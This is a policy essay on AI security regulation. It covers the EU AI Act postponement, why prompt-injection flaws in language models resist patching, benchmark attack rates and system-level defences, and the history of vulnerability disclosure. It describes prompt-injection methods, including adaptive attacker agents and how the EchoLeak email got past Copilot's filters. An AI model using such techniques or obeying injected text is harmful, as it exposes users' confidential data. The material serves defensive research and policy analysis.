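The Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act, applied the idea of waiting for standards. The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 tied the start of the duties for high-risk AI systems to the availability of standards and other support, according to Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act Implementation Faces Further Delays as August 2026 Deadline Approaches*. The proposal set December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest start dates.

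Parliament voted on its amendments on 26 March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Its negotiators reached a provisional deal with the member states in May, The Brussels Times reported. Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June, and the member states followed on 29 June. The final law has no link to standards and fixes the latest dates in the proposal.

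| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including Article 15 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for high-risk systems built into other products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Each member state must have a regulatory sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

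In the preamble, the European Union gives late standards as a main reason for the postponement. Guidance was also late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The legislators argued that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs by more than it was worth. National governments were to blame for some of these delays, since several had still not named an enforcement body in early 2026.

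The postponement also enlarges an exemption. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system first sold before the new date unless its design later changes significantly. If a company launches a CV-ranking program in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies without ever meeting Article 15. It might hesitate to redesign the program to resist a new attack, because a significant change would trigger all the high-risk duties. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design does not change.

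### What the extra time bought

In The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich says the delay was inevitable because companies could not in practice have met the August 2026 date. The timing of the security standard supports his view, since it is due in January 2027, five months after the duty was originally to start. Until then, the maker of the CV-ranking program would have had to guess which tests a regulator would accept.

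The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, replies that the EU has only given itself more time. In her view, the AI Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and the amendments are "more cosmetic than real". This is a little harsh, since legislators also softened the duty on staff training, for example, so that companies must support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it. But her criticism holds for security, because the meaning of "appropriate" in Article 15 still depends on an unfinished standard. Someone who thinks the Act is too weak could make the same criticism.

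The new ban on sexual images is also hard to reconcile with the argument for waiting. Parliament and the member states added it during the negotiations, and it took effect little more than four months after the amendment entered into force. It covers systems that could foreseeably produce such images and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, a phrase about as vague as "appropriate". The legislators did not wait for a harmonised standard to define it. The ban is much narrower than the high-risk rules and its victims are easy to identify, which may justify the difference. Still, the lack of a standard did not by itself rule out a binding duty. The legislators weighed the uncertainty against the harm in each case and reached different answers.

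### Who has a reason to finish the standards

Waiting for standards makes sense only if someone finishes them. Companies employ many of the experts who draft European standards, and some of those companies will have to pay for compliance. Under the Commission's original proposal, a company could have gained from slow drafting, because the duty might have started later. The fixed dates remove most of that advantage, since companies must now comply even if the standard is late, and with less guidance. But legislators have already moved the date once because standards were late, and companies may reasonably expect them to do so again.

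Other companies would gain from a finished standard. Makers that have already paid for good security want a way to prove it to buyers, and testing firms want something to test against. So far, the record is mixed on whether finishing the standards depends on an early start date. CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, April 2025, even though the August 2026 start date was still in place. Work continued when a postponement was widely expected, and the draft security standard went out for review in May 2026.

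The standards for the Cyber Resilience Act have slipped too, by two months at one stage, but the start date of the law's main duties has not moved. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law, each slip leaves manufacturers less time to test their products against a finished text. Manufacturers of some important products can assess their own work only if they apply a harmonised standard or an approved substitute. Otherwise, they must pay an outside assessor. This gives them a strong reason to want the standards finished, as long as they believe the date will hold.

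Instead of postponing the rules, the Commission could also have adopted "common specifications", binding technical requirements that the AI Act allows it to write if standards bodies fail to deliver. CADE reports that the Commission planned non-binding guidelines instead. Companies have more influence in a standards body than in the Commission, so a credible threat to write common specifications would give them a reason to finish the standards. But the Commission has missed its own deadlines for guidance, which makes the threat less credible.

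The postponement has also slowed some of the learning. Member states now have until August 2027 to open their sandboxes, so regulators in some countries may have only four months of supervised tests before Article 15 applies to stand-alone systems.

Britain is waiting for an agreement between governments. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. A parliamentary committee had called for a dedicated British AI bill in September, but Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles first. Suppliers sell across borders, so common principles could save them from conflicting national rules. But CEN and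 CENELEC at least have a publication date for their standard, while the compact needs the consent of governments that lose nothing if a British bill is late. Until there is a bill, Britain's code of practice for AI security remains voluntary.

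## Whether flaws in AI models can be fixed as software flaws are

Waiting to regulate makes most sense if engineers will eventually be able to fix flaws in AI models that they cannot fix now. A law could then require developers to patch their models, much as the Cyber Resilience Act requires security updates for other software. If the flaws remain unfixable, lawmakers have to decide what to do about products that stay vulnerable for as long as people use them.

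### From discovery to repair

Suppose the law firm's website has a box where visitors search for a lawyer by surname. A researcher finds that typing certain text into the box makes the site display private records, and she tells the company that wrote the software. The flaw gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue, so that people discussing it know they mean the same one. A programmer finds the faulty lines, rewrites them, and checks that the attack fails and the search box still works. The company releases the new code as a patch, and the flaw is gone from the website once the law firm installs it. Companies can be slow to write patches and customers slow to install them, but everyone can tell when the flaw has been fixed.

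Now suppose the researcher finds an email that makes the firm's AI assistant forward a client's correspondence. The model's developer has no faulty lines of code to rewrite, but it can add this email and many similar ones to the training data, train the model further and try the email again. If the attack then fails, the developer knows that the model resists this email and perhaps others like it, but not whether the weakness is gone.

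Fixes may be easier to distribute for AI models than for ordinary software, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every customer at once. But if the developer has published the model's parameters for anyone to download, it cannot make people replace their copies.

### Why model flaws are harder to remove

Musser and colleagues listed four differences between flaws in models and flaws in ordinary software. One is that model flaws come from a complicated interaction between the training data and the training algorithm. Developers struggle to predict these flaws before training is complete, and afterwards they cannot test every input. An email, for example, can contain almost any text, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

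Unlike a software patch, a repair to an AI model may also require retraining, which can be expensive, can make the model worse at ordinary tasks, and may not work. Recent evidence on whether it works is mixed. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, then used its prompt injections to train GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to GPT-Red. But Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same trick thousands of times, so a developer can add examples without adding variety. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) likewise found that this kind of training remains brittle when the examples cover too few attack strategies.

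Model flaws also vary between versions and settings, so an attack or defence that works in one case may not work in another. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5 model and 5.9 percent of the time against its Sonnet 5 model, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). In tests of agents that use a web browser, Opus 5 did worse than Sonnet 5, with rates of 3.7 percent without extra safeguards and 0.93 percent respectively, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Changing a setting can matter as much as changing the model. In tests by the technology company Cisco, attackers who could keep a conversation going succeeded against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 88.3 percent of the time, but only 43.5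 percent of the time with its reasoning mode on, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*.

A newer version of an AI model is not always safer. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* judged Mythos 5 and its safeguards less effective at blocking prompt injection than earlier versions. With ordinary software, users can normally remove a flaw by installing the version announced as fixing it.

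Finally, it is often unclear what counts as a flaw. Musser and colleagues give the example of a person whose sunglasses make a facial recognition system less accurate. That person could be attacking the system or just wearing sunglasses because it is sunny. Testers of prompt injection must also decide what to count. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, count an attack as successful if it makes an agent do anything unrelated to its task, however harmless. In one of their scenarios, an agent booking a tutoring session is tricked into recording someone's vital signs in a health tracker. They argue that a reliable agent would ignore the injected text, and that an attacker could combine several harmless steps into a harmful attack. A tester who counted only thefts would report far fewer flaws in the same model.

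Musser and colleagues acknowledged that ordinary software has some of this uncertainty too. But they expected the differences as a whole to make developers who cannot fully patch a flaw more likely to leave the system online and reduce the risk by other means. That is roughly what has happened. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, published in December 2025, described how the company uses automated attacks to find and "patch" exploits in its browser agent. In the same month, according to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The patches removed particular exploits but left the underlying weakness, so they are mitigations for prompt injection as a whole.

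### Commands and data in databases and language models

The flaw in the law firm's search box is a case of SQL injection, named after the language that programs use to query databases. A badly written website inserts whatever the visitor types into the middle of a database command. If the visitor types SQL code, the database may run it. Prompt injection looks very similar, because the assistant's software also joins its own instructions to text from a stranger. The NCSC once suggested that it might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025).

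David C now considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, because SQL injection can be fixed completely. A programmer can write a "parameterised" query, which gives the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The command is already set, so the database treats anything in the gap only as a value to look up, such as a surname, however many times an attacker tries.

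The remedy works because a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model receives both as a single sequence of tokens. Developers can mark untrusted text as data, train the model to prioritize its operator's instructions, or scan incoming text for attacks, but David C describes all of these as attempts to impose that distinction on a technology that lacks it. He is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases.

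His argument concerns current language models, and he presents it as very likely. Someone may yet build a model that keeps instructions and data apart. Even then, the email assistant would sometimes have to take instructions from an email. A visitor's surname never needs to act as a command, but a lawyer may reasonably tell the assistant to "do what Maria asks in her email". The assistant must then work out whether the message came from Maria and whether the lawyer would want it to do everything the message asks.

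Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites, few of which had dealt with the risk. Safe, parameterised queries became the default only after a decade of break-ins. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications, this time without an equivalent safeguard.

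### How well defences hold up

Testers used to try a fixed list of attacks, but by mid-2025 those attacks no longer worked on new models. Real attackers can change their approach when an attack fails. Kurakin and colleagues report that in autumn 2025 researchers used a language model to keep rewriting attacks against twelve published defences. The attacks' success rates rose from almost zero to more than 90 percent.

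*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks* measured the same effect on two small models. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack against each defence worked 21.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 41.8 percent for the most successful adaptive attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they drew from cases already known to be vulnerable.

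In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public challenge, contestants tried to make an email assistant much like the law firm's send a message nobody had asked for. Many of their emails triggered the sending tool, but a detector caught them. The organisers tried three kinds of detector: a classifier that examines text, a tool called TaskTracker, and a second language model acting as judge. Detection was useful, though some emails got past both the model and the detector. Almost no attacks worked on a small model called Phi-3 when the software marked outside text as data and the prompt was long, but this may have been because the model could not cope with the complicated formatting, not because the defence worked.

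*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gave the attacker more time. An automated agent spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets, learning from each failure, and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine arrangements of defences. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested with their default safety settings, all leaked every secret. When a filter written in ordinary code checked each answer before the user saw it, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. A law firm could not easily get the same result, because a filter can detect a known password more reliably than it can recognise the substance of a confidential letter that has been reworded.

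### What current models achieve

The newest models are much harder to manipulate. Part of the evidence comes from a public competition on Gray Swan's website, sponsored by the British government's AI Security Institute and several AI laboratories. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026) describes the competition, in which contestants attacked 13 anonymised models and tried to produce 37 kinds of bad behaviour. According to Kurakin and colleagues, attacks saved from that competition now succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

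Developers' own figures have improved too. In November 2025, single strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on an older Gray Swan benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. With 100 attempts, attackers succeeded 63 percent of the time. The following February, VentureBeat reported results for Opus 4.6 that ranged from much better to much worse, depending on where the model was working. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives August figures for the GPT-5.6 models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further gain in September.

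| Model | Test of indirect attacks | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% on one attempt, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Restricted coding environment | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
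| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | OpenAI's automated attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's automated attacks | 0.21% |

The rows come from different tests, so only the two OpenAI figures are comparable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, reports that the model is the company's most robust so far on an external benchmark of indirect attacks. Not every developer has kept up. When Opus 5 came out, the best non-Anthropic model on the newer Gray Swan benchmark was Muse Spark, and attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts 16.5 percent of the time.

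Repeated attacks on Opus 4.5 succeed less often than the rate for a single attempt would suggest. If each attack had an independent 4.7 percent chance of working, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99 percent of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). The actual figure is 63 percent, which suggests that the model resists some attacks almost every time. But an attacker can also try many targets. At a success rate of 0.21 percent, a criminal who sent one email to each of 10,000 firms with the same assistant would get through at about 21 of them. TechRepublic points out that such percentages describe attempts in a test environment, not the probability of a real breach. Most criminals are probably less skilled than OpenAI's automated attacker, but OpenAI trains its models against that kind of attacker, so a good score partly reflects that training.

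Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how AI models perform against increasingly capable attackers. They built 100 scenarios and set teams of AI agents to search for text that would divert the target model, with the agents sharing notes and their best results. The targets were four versions of Gemini, with the protections outside the model switched off, and several models with downloadable parameters, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The downloadable models were remarkably easy to divert. Some attacks from the strongest attackers succeeded against even the most robust models, and every model did significantly worse as the attacker became more capable.

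The test was harsh in some respects. Because the diversions were harmless, a model could not resist them by detecting a dangerous request, as it might if a stranger asked for a client's file. The attacking agents also saw a score after each attempt, while a stranger who emails a law firm usually sees nothing, though that stranger could buy the same assistant and practise on it first. The more awkward result for a regulator is that a model's score depends so much on the attacker that a product which passes a test in July can fail in November, unchanged, against a stronger attacker.

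### Securing the system around the model

If the product maker can secure the assistant, it does not have to secure the model. AWS's "security box" and the controls in NIST's catalogue rest on this idea, and tests have begun to show how well they work.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) examined Progent, software that checks an agent's actions against a policy. Without Progent, attacks succeeded 58 percent of the time when the agent worked in the messaging program Slack and 19 percent of the time in a banking application. With it, they succeeded 4.2 percent of the time on average, and an attack designed to get around Progent succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. The researchers wrote that attack by hand and used a fairly weak model, so a more inventive attacker might succeed more often. Progent's protection depends on its policy, so the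 language model that can update the policy gives attackers another target. Progent's developers had found a similar range of success rates when they attacked that model.

The quality of the safeguards matters a great deal. Anthropic found that an adaptive attacker beat Opus 4.5 in a browser 8.0 percent of the time with no safeguards, 7.6 percent with the old ones and 1.4 percent with improved ones. In the graphical interface where Opus 4.6 did badly, safeguards cut the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 percent, which is still too high to be reassuring. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with two safeguards, one that scans incoming text and another that blocks dangerous actions. That is a very good result, but even if those scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, it would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent.

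A stricter design separates the model that reads from the model that acts. David C cites work by Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on this approach. In their design, one model plans the task from the user's request and never receives the stranger's text. A second model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes information between them, tracks where it came from, and blocks it from going anywhere the rules forbid.

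Suppose the law firm's assistant answers 20 routine emails a day for each lawyer and saves three minutes on each, or an hour in all. If it works without restriction, a stranger who manipulates the model may be able to reach the whole mailbox. If the firm had the lawyer approve every reply, at a minute each, the assistant would still save 40 minutes, but the lawyer might stop reading the replies closely.

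The product maker could also split the work. A model with no tools reads each email and picks one of ten standard replies, such as an offer of an appointment. Ordinary software then sends that reply only to the person who wrote. If this handles 12 of the 20 emails and the lawyer approves drafts for the other eight, the assistant saves 52 minutes a day. A stranger who manipulates the model can get the wrong standard reply or put a strange draft in front of the lawyer, but cannot get the client's correspondence, because the model has no access to it.

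So in this example the protection takes eight minutes a day and lowers the quality of replies somewhat. The model drafting a reply to a client could not consult the client's file, and the lawyer would have to add anything that depended on it. The design also does not protect against a false summary. It suits the email assistant better than an agent whose users expect it to do anything they ask, because the maker of that agent cannot list the permitted replies in advance.

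Many organisations have not taken even the simpler precautions. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in which 74 percent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed and only 22 percent applied access controls consistently. Even if a sound design is available, a lack of demand from buyers can still keep it from being adopted.

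### Limiting what a system may do

David C advises that a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Another view is that this advice should be legally binding, so that a supplier could not let a system send mail, move money or open confidential files based on untrusted text until the supplier could defend the system against manipulation.

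The case for such a limit is stronger than it would have been for databases. A law against SQL injection could have required parameterised queries, and companies would have kept all the benefits of their websites. Language models have no equivalent fix that a law could require, so a legislator who wants to prevent the harm has to restrict what a manipulated model can do, which may mean losing some useful functions.

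Choi's economic model helps to show when the sacrifice is worthwhile. A company chooses how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on security (d). Its profit is:

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

Here θ is how capable the AI is, μ is how ready the company is to use it, and λ is how much damage a breach does. The first terms are the gains from AI minus the cost of reorganising work around it. The fraction α/(α + d) is the chance of a breach, which rises with deployment and falls with security spending. It is multiplied by the loss, λαθ, which grows with capability because Choi assumes that companies give more capable systems more access before they have learned to contain them.

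If λθ is at least 1, the company's best level of deployment is θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ), where θ is the model's capability. With μ at 6 and λ at 4, raising capability from 1 to 4 lowers the best level of deployment from 4 to 3, and it returns to 4 only when capability reaches 9. Choi calls this a deployment paradox, in which a better model can be a reason to use AI less when breaches are costly and controls are weak.

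A company will not hold back enough if other people bear the losses. The table applies Choi's equation to invented numbers in arbitrary units. The capability is 4, and a breach does damage of 4, of which the law firm bears a quarter and its clients the rest. The last column counts everyone's losses.

| Policy | Deployment | Security spending | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 7 | 7 | −17.5 |
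| Best limit on deployment alone | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Best limit combined with required security spending | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Controls that cut breach damage by three quarters, no limit | 9 | 0 | 13.5, minus the cost of the controls |

A limit on deployment alone is much better than no rule but is a second-best policy, because the firm still ignores its clients' losses when it decides how much to spend on security. The regulator has to hold deployment very low to compensate. Better containment does more good unless it costs more than 9. Choi restricts the argument to companies that give more capable systems more access, and says the paradox weakens or disappears when good controls break that link. The equation also assumes a company knows its own risks, which a law firm buying an email assistant probably does not.

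Whether a legal limit is second best therefore depends on what it limits. A ban on email assistants in law firms would restrict deployment, while a rule that an assistant may not send mail while it reads a stranger's message restricts the assistant's authority. In Choi's terms, the second rule works more like the controls in the last row. The firm can still use the assistant as widely as it likes, and a breach does less damage. People who want to secure the system around the model and people who want to limit the model's use can both support such a rule, though they differ over whether a supplier should be free to decline it.

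They also differ over when a limit should end. A limit that lasts "until it can be defended" could be permanent if that means until nobody can manipulate the model. If it means until the model reaches a certain score, a stronger attacker could make the score worthless within months. A regulator could instead test the rest of the system by replacing the model with a simple program that always requests the most harmful action available, then checking that the software blocks it. A supplier that passed could offer the feature even if its model were easy to fool.

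The CV-ranking program could not pass such a test, because a manipulated ranking is itself the harm. A strict law would keep the program off the market, or allow it only where staff also read every CV, which removes most of the reason to buy it. Employers would then go back to having staff skim 2,000 applications. Staff make mistakes too, and a legislator would need to know how often before deciding that the law left applicants better off.

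## How flaws are reported, and whether researchers need legal protection

Someone must work out how an AI assistant fails before a product maker can restrict it or a regulator can test the restriction. In ordinary software, that person is often an outsider, such as a student or a security consultant, who must then decide whom to tell and when. The accepted rules for that decision took decades to form.

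### The Morris worm and the first response team

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It spread by exploiting flaws in two common utility programs, guessing passwords, and using a feature that let users move between trusted machines without a password. It destroyed no files, but copies piled up until many machines could do no other work.

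Press accounts said the worm had infected about 6,000 of the just over 60,000 computers then on the internet, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. That figure was shaky because someone had reportedly taken an estimate that 10 percent of machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were infected and applied it to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who questioned users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate, or roughly 2 to 5 percent.

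Within about a day, university experts found ways to stop the worm, but they had trouble telling others. Spafford recalls in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that a warning he emailed from Purdue University at 8:18 the next morning did not reach the University of Maryland until nine that evening. Many sites had disconnected to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the fixes. GAO found that people who spotted the worm did not know whom to tell.

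The Pentagon's research agency responded within weeks by setting up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, now called the CERT Coordination Center. It began with five staff and more than 100 outside specialists on call. It could recommend a fix but had no authority to make anyone install it.

Prosecutors used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which nobody had yet used against a program like this. GAO doubted that sending a virus by email would count as unauthorised access, since anyone may send email. A jury still convicted Morris in January 1990. He was the first person convicted under the Act, according to the FBI's account, *The Morris Worm*, and he received probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the verdict in *United States v. Morris* (1991). It ruled that prosecutors had to prove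 that Morris meant to enter the computers, but not that he meant to do damage. It also rejected his claim that he had only exceeded the access he already had, partly because he had used the mail and lookup programs for something other than their intended function.

### The dispute over publishing flaws

The worm also showed how slowly companies repaired their products. GAO reported that some vendors held a fix back until their next software release, which could take six to nine months. One vendor explained that a single flaw might need about a dozen different patches, that it had to check each one for new holes, and that it did not know all its customers because contractors had resold its machines.

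In the 1990s, vendors often dismissed reported flaws as "theoretical", so some hackers published them on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, according to Goerzen and Coleman's *Hacking Security*. This practice, called full disclosure, pressured vendors and let administrators protect their own machines, but it also revealed the flaws to criminals. ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws* quotes the security expert Marcus Ranum, who said full disclosure was creating "armies and armies of script kiddies", meaning unskilled attackers who run other people's tools.

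The pressure seems to have worked on the largest vendors. In *Do security holes demand full disclosure?*, a member of the hacker group L0pht, writing as Weld Pond, said that Microsoft and Lotus had recently taken only two weeks to fix flaws he reported, and that most researchers now told the vendor before going public. He was an advocate describing his own reports, and he admitted that the internet was still full of security problems, but two weeks was much shorter than the delays GAO had found.

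In October 2000 the CERT Coordination Center adopted a compromise under which it would pass a report to the vendor and publish the flaw after 45 days, normally whether or not a patch was ready. This is a form of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after an agreed time. Goerzen and Coleman say that hackers and vendors were writing such policies together by the early 2000s. The dispute over disclosure continued, and *Responsible Disclosure Remains in Murky Waters* (Prince, 2010) reported on it in June 2010, after a Google engineer published a flaw in Windows XP.

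People also needed a common name for each flaw. According to the CVE Program, security databases had no shared names before 1999, so comparing the results of two scanning tools took a lot of work. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list opened in September 1999 with 321 entries. MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity* reports that by the list's 25th anniversary, more than 400 organisations in 40 countries could add to it.

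Meanwhile, researchers faced legal threats. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. In April 2001 the American recording industry's trade association warned Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, that he risked legal action if he presented a paper on defeating watermarks in digital music. He withdrew it, sued, and presented it that August. In July 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer who had come to Las Vegas to speak about weaknesses in Adobe's electronic books. The following year Hewlett-Packard invoked the same law against researchers after one of them published a flaw in its version of Unix, but it soon backed down. The Act already had narrow exceptions for encryption research and security testing. In 2015 the Library of Congress, which can grant temporary exemptions, added a broader one for security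 research.

Companies gradually found that paying researchers worked better than threatening them. Netscape offered the first well-known "bug bounty", a reward for reporting a flaw, in 1995. Google followed in 2010 and Microsoft in 2013. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Research counts as good-faith only if it aims solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, the researcher takes care to avoid harm, and the findings serve mainly to improve security. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and a later attorney general could withdraw it.

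| Step towards accepted practice | Date | Time after the worm |
|---|---|---|
| Response team founded | November 1988 | Weeks |
| CVE list opens | September 1999 | 10 years 10 months |
| CERT publishes flaws after 45 days | October 2000 | 11 years 11 months |
| US federal agencies must accept outsiders' reports | September 2020 | 31 years 10 months |
| Justice Department's policy on good-faith research | May 2022 | 33 years 6 months |

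Technical people took about twelve years to agree on the outline of a practice for reporting flaws. The American government took another twenty to require its own agencies to adopt it and to stop treating researchers who followed it as possible criminals. AI security can build on the institutions that came out of those years.

### The Copilot flaw from report to fix

In January 2025, Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot that let an attacker steal data by sending an email. The email had to get past several defences. Microsoft's filter for planted instructions missed it because it read as if it were meant for a person. Another defence removed links to outside websites but missed links in an unusual format. A third limited where the user's software could load images from, but it allowed a Microsoft service that an attacker could use to pass the data on.

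Aim says that Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May, and that Aim agreed to wait. On 11 June Microsoft published entry CVE-2025-32711 in the CVE list, which describes the flaw as "command injection" in Copilot. Microsoft said it had already fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and that it had affected no customers. Aim then published its research.

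This was a standard case of coordinated disclosure, though it took about five months, far longer than the 45 days that CERT allows. If Aim had published in March, it would have drawn attention to the flaw while every Copilot customer was still exposed. Waiting avoided that, but customers remained vulnerable to anyone else who found the same flaw. Microsoft closed the routes by which data could escape but did not fix the weakness in the underlying model.

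### What a catalogue entry can describe

Musser and colleagues report that experts at a 2022 workshop on AI flaws thought the CVE list and coordinated disclosure were probably broad enough for many kinds of AI flaw. Dempsey took a similar view in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), but he wanted the government to state for a while that existing disclosure policies include AI, because otherwise many people might not realise it.

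The Copilot entry fits the list well because it describes a product whose software let data out. Anyone with the attack email could check whether the route was open. An entry is much harder to write when the flaw is that a model sometimes misbehaves.

Suppose a researcher finds a sentence that makes an assistant ignore its instructions, and it works in 3 of 20 attempts. The developer tries it 20 times and it never works. Both may have tested honestly, because if the true success rate is 5 percent, the developer had a 36 percent chance of never seeing the attack work (0.95²⁰). The developer would have to run it 59 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it work at least once. If the developer changed the model between the two tests, the researcher and the developer may have tested different products.

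A useful report on such a flaw therefore has to give the number of attempts and successes, the date, and the model's version and settings. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for AI flaw reports that would record such details. But somebody would still have to decide what success rate makes the behaviour a vulnerability. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, it excluded most misbehaviour by its models, saying that such problems are not separate bugs that a company can fix directly.

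To use the list, a security team must also be able to tell from a version number whether its software is affected. Lohn and Hoffman point out in *Securing AI* (2022) that many AI systems adapt to their users. A phone that learns its owner's face may accept a deceptive image that would fail on an identical phone belonging to someone else. The team may have to try the attack on each phone to find out whether it works.

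### Who has to be told when products share a model

Software makers have long built on each other's code, so their products can share flaws. In October 1988, a few weeks before the worm, programmers at Berkeley sent out a patch for a flaw in a file-transfer program. Other companies sold versions of Unix with the same flaw, and some had not yet released a patch. According to GAO, intruders used the flaw to break into computers at several sites in November and December. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had patched its machines that ran Berkeley's version but was still waiting for a vendor to supply a patch for others. By announcing the flaw before every vendor had a patch ready, Berkeley protected some users but put others at greater risk.

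Language models create the same difficulty on a larger scale. Thousands of products may use one model, and the person who finds a flaw in the law firm's assistant cannot tell from outside whether the fault lies in the assistant or in the model. If it lies in the model and she tells only the product maker, other products that use the model remain exposed, but if she tells every company that uses it, one of them will probably leak the news. The model's developer is the obvious one to tell, since it has a list of its paying customers, but it may not know what each of them has built. When a developer publishes a model for download, nobody has a list of its users.

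Some flaws affect models from more than one developer. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center published a note on two jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its developer's restrictions) that worked on several competing companies' products. The center could pass the report to each company and then publish it, as it had done with Unix vendors. It is a sensible place to send such reports, though it still cannot make anyone act on them.

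### Publishing a flaw that has no patch

Coordinated disclosure usually ends with a patch. Lohn and Hoffman asked what should happen when no patch will ever come, or when the developer decides a repair would cost too much. In their example, OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3, an early language model, and judged it too minor to justify retraining at an estimated $4.6 million. Even an available repair may not be worth installing. A defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in a photograph may make it easier for them to have a tank appear where there is none.

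Lohn and Hoffman concluded that researchers should tell users as well as vendors about such flaws, since users will have to decide how much risk to accept. They worried about a British government policy of not disclosing flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design". The government's reasoning was that fixing one flaw does not make such software secure. If officials applied the policy to AI, users might never hear about weaknesses they could have worked around.

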